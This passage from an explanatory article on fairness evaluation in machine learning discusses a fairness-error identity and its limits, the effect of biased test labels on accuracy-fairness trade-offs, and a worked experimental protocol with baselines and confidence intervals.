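| Contribution of true and false positive rates | 1.31 | 0.34 |
| Contribution of precision and missed positives | 1.74 | 2.80 |
| Total | 3.05 | 3.14 |

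The lower threshold almost closes the equal opportunity gap but opens a large gap in precision. About 74% of the people invited from group A are suitable. For group B, the share falls from 71% to 52%. Interviewers who notice this might start to distrust invitations to group B. A paper that reported only equal opportunity would not show this drop.

The paper also tested interventions on COMPAS, Adult, German Credit and Bank. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and the total often grew because accuracy fell. On COMPAS, a penalty on unequal scores among positives eventually reversed the direction of the inequality among negatives. On some of the other datasets, both inequalities shrank. The two sides of the equation must be equal mathematically, so finding them nearly equal on real data only checked the calculation.

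The version of the identity for scores requires global calibration, which means the scores are calibrated across the whole population but not necessarily within each group. The researchers recalibrated their models to ensure this, but the equation may not hold for a method with uncalibrated scores. Yes-or-no decisions avoid this problem because the proof builds a calibrated score from them.

A bigger limitation is that the terms can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. Suppose one contribution is +5 and the other is −2, for a total of 3. An intervention that changes them to +3 and 0 brings both closer to zero but leaves the total the same. The identity fixes only the weighted sum, so it doesn't prove that reducing one gap must widen another. A gap in one direction also doesn't make up for the harm that a gap in the other direction does to a person.

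The equation also leaves out demographic parity. The gap in the company's selection rates shrank from 20 points to 14, but the equation has no term for that improvement. It also measures error by MSE, so an intervention can change the total without changing accuracy. A fair comparison should report precision for each group alongside true and false positive rates, because a large improvement in one of these metrics may come with a loss in another.

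### When the test labels are biased

Nearly all these measures, and accuracy, treat the test labels as correct. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that papers often acknowledge that labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias. If the labels are wrong more often for one group, a method that corrects them will appear to make mistakes.

Suppose the company's past managers correctly labelled all 180 suitable applicants in group A but labelled 40 of the 80 suitable applicants in group B as unsuitable. The table compares a model that reproduces these labels with one that finds every suitable applicant.

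| Model | Accuracy by recorded labels | Accuracy by true suitability | Demographic parity difference | True equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the recorded labels | 100% | 96% | 20 points | 50 points |
| Finds every suitable applicant | 96% | 100% | 10 points | 0 points |

The second model is both more accurate and fairer than the first, but the recorded labels make it appear to sacrifice 4 points of accuracy to halve the demographic parity difference.

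As in the earlier example of arrest records, the perfect model appears to violate equalized odds, because the 40 overlooked applicants count as false positives. But it satisfies equal opportunity by the recorded labels, since it selects everyone recorded as suitable in both groups.

*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves a more general version of this result. If the bias hides a random share of one group's positives, then under certain conditions, training for accuracy on the biased data with an equal opportunity constraint finds the classifier that is most accurate on the true labels. Equalized odds and demographic parity don't guarantee this. The constraint helps most when the bias hides more than half of the group's positives. A model trained for accuracy alone might then reject all the positives in that group, because most people like them have the unfavourable label in the data.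 The proof assumes that the bias hides positives at random. If managers had overlooked mainly applicants from certain schools, even the recorded true positive rate would be misleading.

Defrance and colleagues used data from 856 students to test the effect of biased labels. Each student has two labels, the real school result and a biased prediction by people who saw some of the student's details. The researchers trained every method on the human predictions, then evaluated it against both labels. Fairer models were less accurate when evaluated against the human predictions, as in most papers. But accuracy rose with fairness when the models were evaluated against the real results, and the methods with the better trade-off on the human predictions did worse.

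This is direct evidence that the choice of test labels can reverse a ranking, but it comes from one small dataset. Human predictions contain ordinary mistakes as well as bias, and real school results may reflect unfair treatment at school. The finding may not apply to census data. Defrance and colleagues state that the American Community Survey tasks have no label bias of this kind, because their labels record facts such as whether someone has a job. An intervention that loses accuracy on those labels makes real errors about those facts.

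Few datasets have two sets of labels. Han and colleagues use several performance measures partly for this reason, but that doesn't solve the problem when all the measures rely on the same labels. Researchers can instead add known errors to a dataset's labels. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) describes a design in which researchers train separate models on the original labels, on labels with added errors, and on labels that a correction method has tried to repair, then test all three on the original labels. When the true labels are unknown, the design also tests models on repaired labels. Those results are weaker evidence, because a model trained on labels repaired by the same method will share that method's mistakes.

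### A worked protocol

Suppose a team has a new in-processing method that aims at equal opportunity and uses the protected attribute only in training. The team wants to claim that the method loses less accuracy than others with the same access to that attribute. Before running any experiments, the team writes down this claim, its main metric (the equal opportunity difference) and five relaxation levels, from 1 to 5 points.

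The team chooses six data scenarios. Two use ACSIncome by race, one with a threshold of $50,000 and the other with the median income as the threshold. The others are ACSTravelTime by race, the Dutch census by sex, Adult by sex, and a simulation in which the team hides some of one group's positives but keeps the true labels for testing. The team first measures the original gap in each scenario over several runs and replaces any scenario where the gap is tiny or unstable.

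Small datasets are unsuitable for testing strict fairness limits. If a fifth of Adult goes into the test set, it will include only about 350 women with high incomes, so the margin of error on their true positive rate alone is about 5 points. A test this size can detect a large violation, but it can't confirm that a method meets a 1-point limit.

Each baseline tests a different explanation for a good result.

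| Baseline | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Original model with the protected attribute | Ordinary tuning closes the gap |
| Suppression | Deleting one column closes the gap |
| Random replacement, ending at a constant classifier | The gap shrinks only because accuracy falls |
| Reweighing and exponentiated gradient reduction | Existing training-only methods do as well |
| Thresholds weighted by the probability of each group | Postprocessing without group membership does as well |
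| Group thresholds | Using the attribute openly works better |

Random replacement and the two threshold methods reuse the trained original models, although the weighted thresholds also need a model that predicts group membership. That leaves five methods to train. Each gets 100 random trials in every scenario with each of two base models, gradient boosting and a neural network:

5 methods × 100 trials × 6 scenarios × 2 base models = 6,000 models

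The team records how long each trial takes so that it can also compare methods at equal running time. It does all tuning and threshold setting on validation data, and it keeps a fifth of the people in each scenario in a test set that it doesn't use until the end.

For the final results, the team retrains each chosen version 20 times with new seeds and new splits of the remaining data. The new method and exponentiated gradient reduction each need five versions, one for each relaxation level, and the other three trained methods need one:

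13 versions × 20 runs × 6 scenarios × 2 base models = 3,120 models

The total of 9,120 runs is below the 11,000 models that Cruz and Hardt trained, although neural networks and exponentiated gradient reduction would make many of the runs slow.

In each run, the team subtracts a rival's accuracy from the new method's at the same relaxation level. If this difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across runs, the 95% confidence interval for its average over 20 runs is about ±0.23 points. But every run uses the same test set, so this interval covers only the variation from training. The team also resamples the people in the test set to include the uncertainty about how the difference would change with new people.

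The team plots all five levels as a curve, because a method that wins at 5 points can lose at 1. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) adds a further check by estimating the smallest fairness violation that a given class of models can achieve at each level of accuracy, with a confidence interval around the whole curve. If the new method's violation is above the interval, a better trade-off is available. If it is inside the interval, the data can't show that the method falls short of the best.

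Finally, the team reports each group's selection rate, true positive rate, false positive rate and precision before and after the intervention, to reveal any losses to the privileged group like those Chen and colleagues found.

The results determine what the team can claim.

| Outcome | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Smaller gap than the original model, but worse than random replacement | None in the method's favour, since random replacement gives a better trade-off |
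| Better than random replacement and suppression, but not existing training-only methods | The method works, but accuracy and fairness give no reason to prefer it |
| Better than other methods without access at decision time, but only with equal trials | It is the best of those tested for an organisation that can afford the extra computing time |
| Better than those methods with equal trials and with equal time | It is the best of those tested for an organisation that can't use the attribute at decision time |
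| Better than group thresholds on the original scores, but not on its own unprocessed scores | It produces more accurate scores, and thresholds can provide the fairness |
| Better than group thresholds on both sets of scores | Its training constraint achieves something that thresholds didn't |
| Better in only one or two scenarios | It suits data of that kind, and the team should test this on new data |
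| Less accurate by the recorded labels in the simulation, but more accurate by the true ones | It can correct the kind of label bias that the team simulated |

If the confidence interval for a difference includes zero, the team can say only that it found no clear difference. To claim that the new method is as good as a rival, the team has to decide in advance the smallest loss that would matter, such as 0.5 points of accuracy, and then show that the whole interval lies above −0.5.
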